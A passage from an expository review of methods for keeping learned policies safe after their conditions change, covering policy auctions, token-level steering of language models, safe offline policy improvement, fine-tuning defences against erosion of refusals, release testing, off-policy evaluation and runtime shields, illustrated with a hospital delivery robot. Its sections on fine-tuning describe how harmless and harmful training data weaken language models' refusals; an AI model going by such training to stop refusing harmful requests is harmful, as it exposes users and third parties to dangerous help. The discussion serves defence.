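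Without a penalty for bidding, every policy would learn to bid the maximum. One version of the auction therefore deducts reward from the winner in proportion to its bid, and another deducts it from every bidder. A policy's gain from winning, G, is the value it expects if it takes control minus the value it expects if another policy does. If the blood and the linen have to go down the same corridor, neither policy gains much from control, and both can bid low.

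Shabadi and Mallik analyse bids in a Nash equilibrium, where no policy can do better by changing only its own bid. When only the winner pays and bids can go high enough, the policy with the largest gain wins in any equilibrium without random bidding, provided that its lead is larger than the cost of one unit of bid. When everyone pays and there are at least three policies with distinct leading gains, the equilibrium bids are random, and the policy with the largest gain wins with probability

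$$1 - \frac{G_2}{2G_1}$$

where G₁ and G₂ are the largest and second-largest gains. With gains of 10 and 6, the more urgent request wins 70% of the time.

In the main test, a robot on a grid feeds wandering cats, each of which leaves after a while. The score is the number of cats fed minus the number that leave hungry. The auction where everyone pays scored 73 and the one where only the winner pays scored 49, while the best single policy trained for all the cats scored −14. The auctions also beat a single policy in two Atari games, though the margin in one was small. The system was trained with eight cats at a time and still worked well with 14. Each policy includes a component that compresses the other requests, however many there are, into a summary of fixed size.

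Shabadi and Mallik train the bidding policies together beforehand, so their method can't be used to steer an existing frozen policy. Once trained, the system adapts to new objectives without further training, but only if they are of the same kind. For example, it can't switch from feeding cats to avoiding them. Shabadi and Mallik also acknowledge that one urgent cat in a far corner can outbid a group of slightly less urgent ones, even if serving the group would give a higher total.

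They leave strict priority for safety to future work. If the policy for avoiding bumps bids like any other, the delivery policy can outbid it when a delivery is urgent, much as a large gain in speed can outweigh harm in a weighted sum. And if a patient steps out just after the delivery policy wins, the policy for avoiding bumps can't take control until the next auction. The hospital should therefore enforce its harm rules outside the auction, at every step.

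### Steering language models

Language models can be steered one token at a time. Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) present a method for this in *MAVIS*. They leave the large model frozen and train a small value model for each objective, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. Given an unfinished answer, a value model forecasts how well the finished one will score. At each step the program takes the most probable next tokens and adjusts their probabilities:

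$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) \ \propto\ \pi_0(a \mid s)\, \exp\left(\frac{1}{\eta} \sum_m w_m\, Q_m(s, a)\right)$$

The user sets the weights w, and η controls how far the result may depart from the frozen model. This formula has the same form as the fairness formula, but uses a weighted sum of forecasts instead of a single forecast.

Suppose a user asks a dangerous question, and the frozen model begins its answer with "Sure" 80% of the time and "Sorry" 20% of the time. The harmlessness forecasts are 0.1 for "Sure" and 0.9 for "Sorry", the helpfulness forecasts are 0.9 and 0.2, and η is 0.2 (these numbers are also invented). With all the weight on harmlessness, the probability of "Sorry" rises to 93%. With equal weights it rises to only 24%, so the model still usually agrees to help.

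Training the value models takes several rounds. The program generates answers, produces alternative endings from random points in them, and scores the endings with a reward model. The value model learns the average score of the endings that follow each point. In the next round, the steered model generates the answers, because the frozen model rarely produces some very good endings and a forecast based only on its answers would undervalue the tokens that lead to them.

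Carleton and colleagues report better trade-offs than they got from fine-tuning a model for each objective and combining the results, or from training one value model that takes the weights as an input. Adding an objective requires only one new value model. However, the program considers only the tokens that the frozen model ranks highest. If a refusal isn't among them, the program can't choose one at that step, however heavily it weights harmlessness.

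Using another complete language model as the guide can make a model much less accurate. In *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*, Gan, Li and Luo (2026) studied models that had lost some of their safety through specialised training. They used an earlier method that blends the next-token probabilities of such a model with those of a safer general one. A maths model solved 79% of school maths problems alone, but only 28% when guided by the general model Qwen3-8B. In 85% of the wrong answers, the model had written the correct number, but the guide kept it writing after it should have stopped, and the grader read a later number. Three other guides lowered its accuracy by only about three percentage points, and Gan and colleagues found no reliable way to tell in advance which guides would be harmless.

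Their alternative, CREST, changes the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes while it processes text. It finds a direction in the guide model's hidden states that corresponds to safer answers. A matrix for each layer translates this direction into the specialised model's hidden states, so the two models can have different designs. For each question, the specialised model writes a short trial passage, and a detector scores how dangerous it looks. CREST then adds the safety direction to selected layers, more strongly when the score indicates more danger. It stops steering after a limited number of tokens.

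Gan and colleagues report safety scores up to 22.2% better than competing methods, with the models' specialised skills preserved. The code and maths models improved, and a medical model that was already safe stayed safe. They also argue that CREST can't suppress the end of an answer because it doesn't alter the token probabilities. I think this claim is too strong, because the model computes those probabilities from its hidden states, so changing the states can change when the answer ends. Suppression may be less common because CREST stops steering early, but an answer that becomes dangerous only after that point gets no further correction.

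## Updating the policy with new data

Switching and steering rely on behaviour that some model has already learned. Suppose the wet weather lasts and the hospital lowers its limit to 0.3 bumps a day. Policy C, the gentlest stored policy, causes 0.5 on a wet floor, so none of the stored policies meets the limit. The robot would have to start braking metres earlier than it did in training, and steering can't produce this if both the frozen policy and the steering model learned to brake on dry ground. The living-room robot had a similar problem with the harder route it never learned. In such cases someone has to train the policy further on new data, which changes the parameters the hospital has tested.

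### Staying close to the old policy

Many methods limit how far an update can move the policy from the old one. A KL penalty does this in steering and can also be used in training. The idea is that a policy that behaves almost like a safe one should be almost as safe.

Suppose B passes 20 people a day, and an update may change its behaviour in at most 1% of these encounters. If an encounter can cause at most one bump, the update can add or prevent at most 0.2 bumps a day. On a dry floor B has one bump a day, so the updated policy has at most 1.2, which is within the limit of 2. On a wet floor B has 4, and the update can't bring this below 3.8, which is still above the limit. Keeping the updated policy close to the old one therefore preserves safety only if the old policy is still safe in the new conditions.

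Small changes also add up, so if the hospital compares each update only with the previous one, six updates could raise the dry-floor figure to 2.2 bumps. It should instead compare every update with one fixed policy whose harm it has measured. Where it compares them also matters, because two policies that behave alike in the corridor logs may behave differently at the top of the stairs.

### Improving every objective from logged data

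Even a small update can raise the weighted total while making one objective worse. In *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping), Satija, Thomas and colleagues (2021) prevent this by requiring the new policy to do about as well as the old one on each objective. The algorithm learns only from recorded runs, so the robot doesn't have to experiment in the ward.

The inputs are the baseline policy, the logs it produced, and the operator's preference weights. From the logs, the algorithm estimates where each action leads and what it earns on each objective. It also computes an error bound e for each action in each state, which shrinks as the number of recorded examples grows. Then, in each state x, it looks for the action probabilities with the highest weighted value that satisfy two constraints:

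$$\sum_a e(x,a)\,\left|\pi(a \mid x) - \pi_b(a \mid x)\right| \le \epsilon, \qquad \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\,A_k(x,a) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every objective } k$$

Here π_b is the baseline policy, and A_k is the advantage of an action, the expected gain on objective k from taking that action instead of the baseline's usual mix of actions in that state. The first constraint keeps the new policy close to the baseline where data are scarce. The second prevents an expected loss on any objective.

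Suppose that at a busy junction, rushing adds 2 deliveries and 1 bump compared with the baseline's average, while a detour loses half a delivery and prevents 1 bump. With a weight of 1 on each objective, rushing scores 1 and the detour 0.5, so a robot maximizing a plain weighted sum would always rush. The second constraint forbids this because bumps would rise. The best permitted policy is to rush half the time and take the detour otherwise, which adds 0.75 deliveries and leaves bumps unchanged. The first constraint may rule out even this policy if the logs contain few detours. The error bound for detours might then be 0.5, and with ε at 0.1 the robot couldn't raise the probability of a detour by more than 0.2.

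Satija and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy satisfies the following in every state and for every objective:

$$V_k^{\pi}(x) - V_k^{\pi_b}(x) \ \ge\ -\frac{\epsilon\, v_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

where v_max is the largest possible value, and δ is the accepted risk that the logs are misleading. Adding objectives barely weakens the guarantee, because the error bounds grow only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

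The guarantee can be very loose, though. With γ at 0.99 and ε at 0.1, it allows a loss of ten times v_max, which is more than any policy could lose. With ε at 0.01, it still allows a loss of v_max. The researchers used these settings, so the evidence that the method is safe in practice comes from their experiments.

In the first experiment, an agent crossed 100 randomly generated grids containing pits. An update counted as a failure if the new policy took longer than the baseline or spent more time in pits. Updates that only maximised the weighted total often failed, regardless of the amount of data. Adding only the second constraint still led to frequent failures when data were scarce. With both constraints and a small enough ε, the failure rate stayed below the 10% target with as few as 10 recorded runs.

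The second experiment used intensive-care records from 20,954 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One objective was survival, scored as 100 if the patient lived and −100 if the patient died. The other objective penalised treatments that doctors had rarely given to patients in the same state.

| Policy | Weights on survival and common treatment | Estimated survival score | Penalty for rare treatments |
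|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | None | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Weighted total | 1 and 0 | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| Multi-objective SPIBB | 1 and 0 | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| Weighted total | 1 and 1 | 87.2 | 2.4 |
| Multi-objective SPIBB | 1 and 1 | 86.8 | 2.5 |

With all the weight on survival, the plain method doubled the penalty for rare treatments, while multi-objective SPIBB stayed close to what the doctors did. Both methods did well at equal weights, so the constraints mainly protect against badly chosen weights. Doctors usually gave no vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) in 722 of the 750 patient states. A policy trained only for survival recommended them in 562 of those states, compared with 93 for multi-objective SPIBB at equal weights. All the survival scores are estimates from past records, and Satija and colleagues warn that the policies aren't ready for use on patients.

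The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, a state description that includes everything relevant to what happens next, and a known policy that produced all the logs. It also assumes that the logs come from the environment in which the new policy will run, and the researchers leave changing environments out of scope. A wet floor violates that assumption, and if the robot can't sense the water, its state description is also incomplete. A thousand recorded stops on a dry floor give a very small error bound around a braking distance that is wrong for the wet floor, and more dry-floor data only shrink the bound. A preference shift doesn't cause this problem, because the operator can enter new weights and run the algorithm on the same logs.

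If the hospital kept only the logs from wet days, the guarantee would apply again, but it would compare the new policy with B on a wet floor, where B has 4 bumps a day. Satija and colleagues also describe a version with an absolute limit, which returns no policy if the data can't support one. With a limit of 2 bumps and only a week of wet-floor logs, the hospital would probably get no policy and would have to run C while it collected more data.

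### Making an unsafe policy safer

Staying close to the starting policy doesn't help if that policy is unsafe. *PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) starts with policies that earn high rewards but far exceed their cost limits, and makes them safer using only recorded runs.

They use 100 safe runs with high rewards and 20 unsafe runs. Direct preference optimisation needs a better and a worse action in the same state, but two recorded runs seldom pass through exactly the same state. The program therefore takes a state and action from a safe run, has the current policy propose an alternative, and treats the alternative as worse. For an unsafe run, it treats the alternative as better. The loss for an example from a safe run is

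$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(a^+ \mid s)}{\pi_0(a^+ \mid s)} - \log\frac{\pi(a^- \mid s)}{\pi_0(a^- \mid s)}\right]\right) - \lambda \log \pi(a^+ \mid s)$$

where a⁺ and a⁻ are the better and worse actions, π₀ is the starting policy, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The first term makes the better action more likely relative to the worse one than it was at the start. The second imitates the safe run, and λ sets its strength. In a test without the second term, the policy's reward collapsed within 10,000 training steps. That term also solves the problem of an unsafe starting point, because it keeps the policy close to safe runs instead of to its old behaviour.

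This table shows the published results averaged over 12 simulated tasks, including running, swimming and driving to a goal. The cost limit is 1.

| Method | Reward | Cost | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.87 | 5.65 | 0 |
| PREFINE | 0.65 | 0.36 | 11 |
| Imitating safe runs | 0.57 | 2.14 | 6 |
| SafeDICE, which learns a cost model | 0.54 | 0.69 | 10 |
| Preference learning without imitation | 0.44 | 0.96 | 7 |
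| CPQ, which penalises unsafe actions | 0.15 | 0.59 | 10 |

PREFINE has the best averages of the five training methods. However, the reward fell in 11 of the 12 tasks, by about a quarter on average, although Verma and colleagues write that PREFINE retains expert-level performance. In one task, where a ball has to move fast, the reward fell from 0.95 to 0.41. In another, where a car drives in a circle, the cost was still 1.23.

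In these tests, the researchers sorted runs by recorded cost instead of having people compare them, so the results don't show how well the method works when people judge inconsistently. They also tested the policies under the same physics as the recordings. To use PREFINE on a wet floor, the hospital would first need safe runs on that floor, and B produces few of those.

### Relearning after a large change in dynamics

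When the old behaviour no longer works, a method has to be able to abandon it. In *Survival of the Fittest* (2024), Paul and Deshmukh present ERPO (evolutionary robust policy optimisation), which begins with a mixture of the old policy and a random one. It tries the mixture in a simulation of the changed environment, improves the new part, and gradually reduces the old policy's share. The update borrows an equation from evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies spread through a population:

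$$\pi_{\text{next}}(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)\, f(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s)\, f(s,a')}$$

Here f is the average return of the runs in which the agent took that action in that state. If two actions start out equally likely and their average returns are 30 and 10, the probability of the better one rises to 75% after one update and 90% after two. Returns must be positive, since a negative one could give a negative probability.

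Paul and Deshmukh tested ERPO on grids where they added holes, cliffs, walls or lava, and on a taxi task where they added barriers. They compared it with three standard algorithms, trained either from scratch or from the old policy, and with training under randomly varied conditions. ERPO generally learned fastest and earned the highest returns. In a grid with walls and lava, the next-best methods needed up to ten times as many steps. However, one algorithm that started from the old policy did better than ERPO on the easiest changed cliff task. On a 100-by-100 grid with 20% new obstacles, ERPO's paths averaged 116 steps, against 118 for Q-learning and 122 for PPO.

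None of these tests measured a separate safety cost. Falling into lava ends the run without a reward, so a good final policy avoids it, but nobody reported how often the agent fell in while learning. The proof that ERPO finds the best policy assumes that every batch of trials visits every state and that the agent earns substantial rewards only at its goal. In a hospital, visiting every state would include collisions. The algorithm never reduces the old policy's share to zero, so an agent following the final mixture can still occasionally walk into lava that has replaced floor.

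### Adapting to new lighting

New lighting changes what a robot sees but not how it should move, so it makes sense to stay close to the old movements. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *EvoHIL* with two real robot arms and six tasks, such as plugging in a USB connector and wiping a table.

During training, an operator demonstrates the task and corrects the robot, and a classifier determines from camera images whether the robot has succeeded. New lighting can cause classification errors, so the robot learns from wrong rewards. EvoHIL therefore retrains the classifier on successes that the operator has confirmed. It never counts the classifier's own predictions as confirmed successes, because training on them could reinforce a confident mistake. In a task where the robot pushed candy, the retrained classifier matched the operator's labels about 96% of the time by the end of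 training, compared with about 46% for a fixed classifier, which is no better than guessing.

The system then uses an image generator to relight the recordings, keeping the actions and rewards the same. It trains the policy on mostly original recordings with some relit ones. Two penalties, called anchors, keep the policy's actions and value estimates close to the earlier ones in states from demonstrations and corrections. In a USB test with a simpler type of policy, the best policy before this stage succeeded every time in the original light but only half the time in the new light. Training on the mixed recordings without anchors gave success rates of 77% in the original light and 67% in the new light. Adding the anchors raised both to 100%.

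The next table shows success rates for the full system under changed lighting, with 60 trials of each method on each task:

| Task | EvoHIL | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|
| USB connector | 100% | 87% |
| Memory module | 100% | 43% |
| Table wiping | 87% | 43% |
| Circuit breaker | 83% | 40% |
| Candy pushing | 93% | 32% |
| Medicine box | 73% | 45% |

These gains are large, but only EvoHIL trained on relit images, and the researchers tested one selected policy per task. They also chose the lighting conditions in advance, so the results don't show how well EvoHIL works in unexpected ones. They didn't measure safety outcomes such as excessive force or damage. The closest figure is how often the operator had to take over, which in the USB task under the most extreme lighting was 1.3% of steps with EvoHIL and 12% with the system it builds on.

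### Language models that stop refusing

If the hospital's robot takes spoken instructions, updating it on harmless delivery conversations could make it more willing to follow a dangerous instruction. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset, has this effect on language models even when the data contain nothing harmful.

In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), Zhang, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on school maths problems or on writing SQL database queries. They then measured how often each model complied with harmful instructions.

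| Model | Data | Before | After 5 epochs | After 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Maths | 1.5% | 7.6% | 14.5% |
| Mistral 7B | Maths | 23.6% | 29.4% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Maths | 12.1% | 14.5% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SQL | 1.5% | 28.5% | 45.0% |
| Mistral 7B | SQL | 23.6% | 34.5% | 62.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | SQL | 12.1% | 27.0% or 21.8% | 52.8% |

(The paper gives two figures for Qwen after five epochs of SQL.) The rate rose in every case and kept rising with more training. Four existing defences, most of which mix refusals into the training data, slowed the rise but didn't stop it. With the best of them, Llama still complied with 25% of harmful instructions after 20 epochs of SQL.

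Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, found the same problem when they trained models on four harmless datasets in turn: general instructions, maths, medical questions and reading comprehension. Averaged over the four stages, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 44% of harmful requests, Qwen2.5 7B with 37% and Qwen3 4B with 17%.

The two papers explain the loss differently. Zhang and colleagues compare gradients, which show how training on given examples would change the model's parameters. They find that the gradients for refusing lie mostly in a few directions, while those for maths and SQL spread over many and often point against the refusal gradients. Learning maths or SQL therefore tends to push the model away from refusing.

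Bach and colleagues attribute the loss to the model's tendency to return to its behaviour before safety training. They argue that the original training data were vastly larger than the safety data and still influence the model more. They blame examples with large gradients, most of which require a short answer where the model would normally write a long one. Training only on such examples moved the model's outputs closer to those it produced before safety training. But the gradients of these examples pointed only weakly towards the old parameters, and only in the final layer.

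Both explanations could be true, since the direction back to the old behaviour may also be the direction that conflicts with refusing. Bach and colleagues also tried capping the size of every gradient. This reduced Qwen2.5's rate only from 37% to 31%, which suggests that the content of the examples matters more than the size of each step.

### Defences during fine-tuning

Bach and colleagues' own defence is to select the data. It computes the gradient for each example and keeps the fifth of the examples whose gradient sizes are closest to the median. This table compares the rates of harmful compliance across the four stages:

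| Defence | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| KL penalty towards the original model | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| Protecting parameters important to earlier tasks | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| Random selection of examples | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Separate parameter directions for each task | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Examples with medium gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |
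| Examples with the smallest gradients | 8.4% | 13.3% | 3.0% |

Selecting medium gradients worked much better than selecting at random, so the benefit doesn't come only from training on less data. Average task performance was as good as or better than with ordinary fine-tuning. The method requires about 51% more computation. The rates varied a lot between stages, so small differences in the table mean little.

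The KL penalty had almost no effect, although it is the most direct way to keep a model close to its original behaviour. I suspect this is the staircase problem again. If the penalty compares the two models on maths and medical questions, it can keep those answers similar while letting the answers to dangerous questions change.

Zhang and colleagues' defence, SPF (safety-preserving fine-tuning), constrains the updates themselves. At each step, it computes the gradient for a single refusal, the answer to a question about bypassing safety checks. If the task gradient points against the refusal gradient, SPF removes the part that lies in the main refusal directions:

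$$G = G_{\text{task}} - U U^{\top} G_{\text{task}}$$

where the columns of U are those directions. In a toy model with two parameters, suppose refusing depends only on the second. If the refusal gradient is (0, 1) and the task gradient is (3, −1), SPF changes the task gradient to (3, 0).

After five epochs on maths or SQL, the models trained with SPF complied with 0% to 4.2% of harmful instructions. Their task scores were within half a percentage point of those from ordinary fine-tuning. For instance, Llama solved 84.7% of the maths problems with SPF and 84.9% with ordinary fine-tuning.

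Most of these models were much safer than before fine-tuning, which is strange because SPF is only supposed to prevent a loss of safety. Mistral's rate fell from 23.6% to 1.8% after fine-tuning on maths. The models may have become more likely to refuse in general, and tests of maths, SQL and exam questions wouldn't show whether they also refuse harmless questions on sensitive subjects. The proof that SPF limits the loss of safety assumes a basic training rule, but the experiments used AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step and can bring back some of what SPF removed.

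A third defence varies the strength of the KL penalty. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, estimate a risk s between 0 and 1 for each batch of training examples, using either the model's internal activations or a second language model as a judge. The risk determines the balance between learning the task and staying close to the original model:

$$L = (1-\beta)\,L_{\text{task}} + \beta\, L_{\text{KL}}, \qquad \beta = \beta_{\min} + (\beta_{\max} - \beta_{\min})\,s$$

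In tests on five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, ordinary fine-tuning on 300 harmful examples raised compliance with harmful requests to about 97%. An adaptive penalty kept it between 2% and 9%, close to the starting rates, while a fixed constraint, strongest on the first words of an answer, allowed 4% to 14%. The adaptive penalty was less effective against training that taught the model to see itself as completely obedient. After that training, Qwen2.5 7B complied with 16% of harmful requests even with the penalty.

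### Whether the loss is avoidable

Goel and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between safety and usefulness arises from training objectives that don't adapt to risk, and isn't fundamental. Bach and colleagues call the loss of safety a structural property of fine-tuning, and their results show a trade-off. Training on the examples with the smallest gradients produced safer models than training on medium-gradient examples, but task performance was 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points lower.

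Goel and colleagues' main comparisons aren't the best test of their claim, because they use harmful or deliberately manipulated data. A risk detector can recognise a request for a weapon, but training on harmless maths problems also erodes refusals. A maths problem would get a low risk score, s, and therefore a weak penalty. Goel and colleagues report that their method preserves safety on harmless data too, but a low risk score can't explain why it would.

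The SPF results are better evidence that the loss of safety is avoidable, because the models learned maths and SQL almost as well without becoming less safe. The gradients still conflict, but the model can apparently learn these tasks without moving in the directions that affect refusals. This may not hold for a subject such as toxicology, where useful and dangerous answers draw on much of the same knowledge. All these models are also small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

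Even a perfect defence may preserve only the model's original safety. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral on harmful examples, SPF reduced its harmful compliance from 98.5% to 24.0%, almost exactly its original rate of 23.6%. An operator who can't accept that rate would have to make the model safer before fine-tuning it.

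## Testing whether safety has survived the adjustment

Suppose the hospital trains a new policy, E, on data from the wet floor, with a target of at most 0.3 bumps a day. Before E runs in a ward, someone has to check whether it meets that limit and whether the training has made anything else worse. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe practical use as a cycle of deployment, log analysis and redeployment, with people overseeing the revisions. They warn that data from one deployment may be a poor fit for the next, because people and technology change. B's good record on dry floors is therefore weak evidence of how E will perform on a wet one.

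### A release procedure

The same procedure works whether the operator has switched, steered or updated the policy:

1. Restate each safety property as a number, with its unit and the conditions in which it has to hold.
2. Measure the old and the new policy in the new conditions.
3. Report every objective separately.
4. Test the whole range of settings that users can reach.
5. Release the policy gradually, with a written rule for stopping.
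6. Keep a fallback that is itself safe in the new conditions.

Each kind of safety property needs its own test. To check a limit on the average number of bumps, staff count bumps over many days. If the limit is instead that at most 1% of days can have more than two bumps, they have to count the days that exceed two. If the robot must never drive down the stairs, engineers check that the mask still works and that the robot can stop before the top step on a wet floor, because the mask can't prevent a slide. To test refusals, they give the robot the same dangerous instructions before and after the update, because even harmless training data can weaken refusals. They should also include harmless instructions, because otherwise a robot that refuses everything would pass.

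Suppose the tests give these results (the figures for E are invented, like the others):

| Policy | Deliveries an hour, dry | Bumps a day, dry | Deliveries an hour, wet | Bumps a day, wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 8 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |
| E | 5.5 | 0.6 | 5 | 0.25 |

The fair comparison is between E and B on the wet floor, where E prevents 3.75 bumps a day. Comparing E with B's old dry-floor figure would understate this as 0.75. Testing only on the wet floor would also miss that E brakes so sharply on a dry floor that people walk into it from behind. The hospital should therefore load C once the floor dries.

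In the apology experiment, protecting the cat often meant displacing the table. An operator could miss this trade-off by checking only a weighted total or only the objective they meant to improve.

### Estimating harm from old logs

Tests in a ward put people at risk, so it would be useful to estimate a new policy's harm from logs that another policy produced. This is called off-policy evaluation. The usual method, importance sampling, gives each logged decision a weight:

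$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

Suppose the old policy takes the fast route on 90% of trips and the new one takes it on 50%. Each logged fast trip gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and each slow trip gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. If fast trips average 0.10 bumps and slow trips 0.02, the old policy averages 0.092 bumps a trip. The weighted average of its logged trips is 0.06, which is the correct prediction for the new policy.

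The estimate is less precise than the number of records suggests, because in 1,000 trips the 100 slow ones carry half the total weight. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \rho_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \rho_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{900 \times 0.56^2 + 100 \times 5^2} \approx 360$$

So the 1,000 records carry about as much information as 360 trips with the new policy itself.

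Long episodes make this much worse, because the weights of successive decisions multiply. With ten decisions a day, a day of only fast trips gets a weight of 0.003, while one with five slow trips gets 165. Each extra decision divides the effective sample size by about 2.8, so 1,000 logged days with five decisions each give about as much information as 6 days of direct testing. With ten decisions a day, the hospital would need nearly 10 million logged days to match 360 days of direct testing.

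This problem is known as the curse of horizon. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) explains that importance sampling gives the right answer on average, but its variance may grow exponentially with the length of the episode. With large numbers of states, no method can avoid this in general without further assumptions. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) proposes weighting each state by how often the two policies visit it, instead of multiplying weights along the whole run. However, *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) shows that this doesn't always reduce the variance when episodes have a fixed length. If one trip doesn't affect the next, the hospital has the simpler option of treating each trip as a separate episode with one decision.

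The old policy must also have taken the actions that the new policy takes. If B never braked as early as E does, its logs contain no examples of such braking to weight, however many years they cover.

Logs from before an environment shift are misleading for a different reason. The weights correct for the robot's choices but not for changes in what those choices lead to. Suppose that on the wet floor fast trips average 0.4 bumps and slow ones 0.05. The new policy then averages 0.225 bumps per trip, nearly four times the estimate of 0.06. As with multi-objective SPIBB, only wet-floor logs can correct the estimate.

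### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose E makes 300 trips past padded dummies on a wet test floor without a bump. If the true chance of a bump is p and the trips are independent, the chance of n clean trips in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on p:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 300 trips the bound is about 1%. If E bumped into someone on more than 1% of trips, 300 trips without a bump would happen less than 5% of the time. If E bumped into someone once during the test, the hospital would need 473 trips in total to support the same claim.

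A bound of 1% a trip may still be too weak. If the robot makes 100 trips a day, that bound allows one bump a day, more than three times the hospital's limit. To support a limit of 0.3 bumps a day, the hospital needs about 1,000 independent, realistic trips without a bump. Passing the same dummy a thousand times on one damp afternoon is weak evidence that the robot will be safe in a crowded corridor on a wetter day.

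Testing many settings and choosing the one with the best result can also make a policy look safer than it is. Suppose the robot has 50 settings, each with a 5% chance of violating a limit in each episode, and the hospital tests each one for 20 episodes. The chance that a given setting shows no violations is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so about 18 of the 50 will have a perfect record. If an operator picks one of them, its record is due to luck, and its violation rate is still 5%. The same problem affected TORA's safety results, because the researchers chose the weights after seeing the scores.

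The remedy is to test the chosen setting again on fresh episodes. If it completes 59 episodes without a violation, the hospital can rule out a violation rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. If users can choose any of the 50 settings, every setting has to pass, and 95% confidence in all 50 at once requires about 135 violation-free episodes for each, or 6,750 in total. This is a good reason to offer users a few fixed settings instead of a free choice of weights.

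Retraining until a version passes has the same flaw. If every version violates the limit in 5% of episodes, each has about a 5% chance of passing the 59-episode test. After 14 attempts, there is about a 50% chance that at least one has passed.

### How a runtime shield works

No practical number of tests can rule out very rare accidents, so operators often add protection while the robot runs. One such protection is a shield, a program that blocks actions a model predicts to be too dangerous. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates a model of the environment, computes the risk of every action in every state, and masks actions whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold.

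The computation works backwards from the accidents. The risk of an action is the probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps if the robot takes that action and then behaves as safely as it can:

$$r_h(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\ \min_{a'} r_{h-1}(s',a')$$

T is the model's transition function. The risk is 1 in an unsafe state, and 0 in any other state once no steps remain.

Suppose the robot approaches a ward door at full speed. There is a 10% chance that someone steps out close in front of it, and on a dry floor even the hardest braking then fails 20% of the time. The risk is 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%, so a shield with a 5% threshold lets the robot continue. On a wet floor, braking fails 60% of the time and the true risk is 6%. But a shield that still uses the dry-floor model computes 2% and lets the robot continue without warning.

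The shield also has to look far enough ahead. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built shields whose probabilities came from the agent's own experience. In one test, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well that can pull it in. In another, it chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one, and the danger on the second road appears late. The table shows how often the final policy was unsafe:

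| Steps the shield looked ahead | Gravity well, unsafe episodes | Gravity well, reward | Two roads, unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 99.2% | 30.4 | 40.1% |
| 6 | 47.1% | 24.6 | 40.1% |
| 25 | 21.5% | 22.2 | 40.1% |
| 75 | 6.9% | 13.6 | 40.1% |
| 100 | 4.0% | 8.3 | 0.0% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1.2 | 0.0% |

On the two roads, a shield with a 75-step look-ahead was no better than no shield. At the gravity well, longer look-aheads kept making the agent safer, but it lost almost all its reward.

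### What a shield guarantees

A threshold of 5% on each action doesn't limit the risk of the whole run to 5%. If the robot passes 20 doors in a day at a 2% risk each, it has a 33% chance of at least one bump, even though the shield approves every action. When every action exceeds the threshold, the shield of Brorholt and colleagues permits the actions whose risk is close to the lowest available. In a simulation of aircraft avoiding each other, the shield had to do this most of the time, and the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes.

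*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) confirms that the common kinds of probabilistic shield give no overall guarantee. It also proves that no shield can both enforce a limit on the probability of harm and always leave safe policies alone. Suppose a coin toss sends the robot to one of two wards each morning. Each ward has a shortcut that always causes a bump, and the hospital accepts a bump on half of all days. A policy that takes only one ward's shortcut meets the limit, but a policy that takes both shortcuts causes a bump every day. On any given morning, the shield can't distinguish the reckless policy from an acceptable one that takes the same shortcut. It must therefore block at least one shortcut, which interferes with a policy that was safe.

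The agent can get around this by committing to a plan. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) give the agent a budget of risk, which it divides among the states that might come next. With a budget of 50%, the robot could allot 100% to the first ward and nothing to the second, and the shield would enforce that choice. They prove that every policy following the shield's rules meets the overall limit. Under some further assumptions, a safe policy also loses little or no reward by following them.

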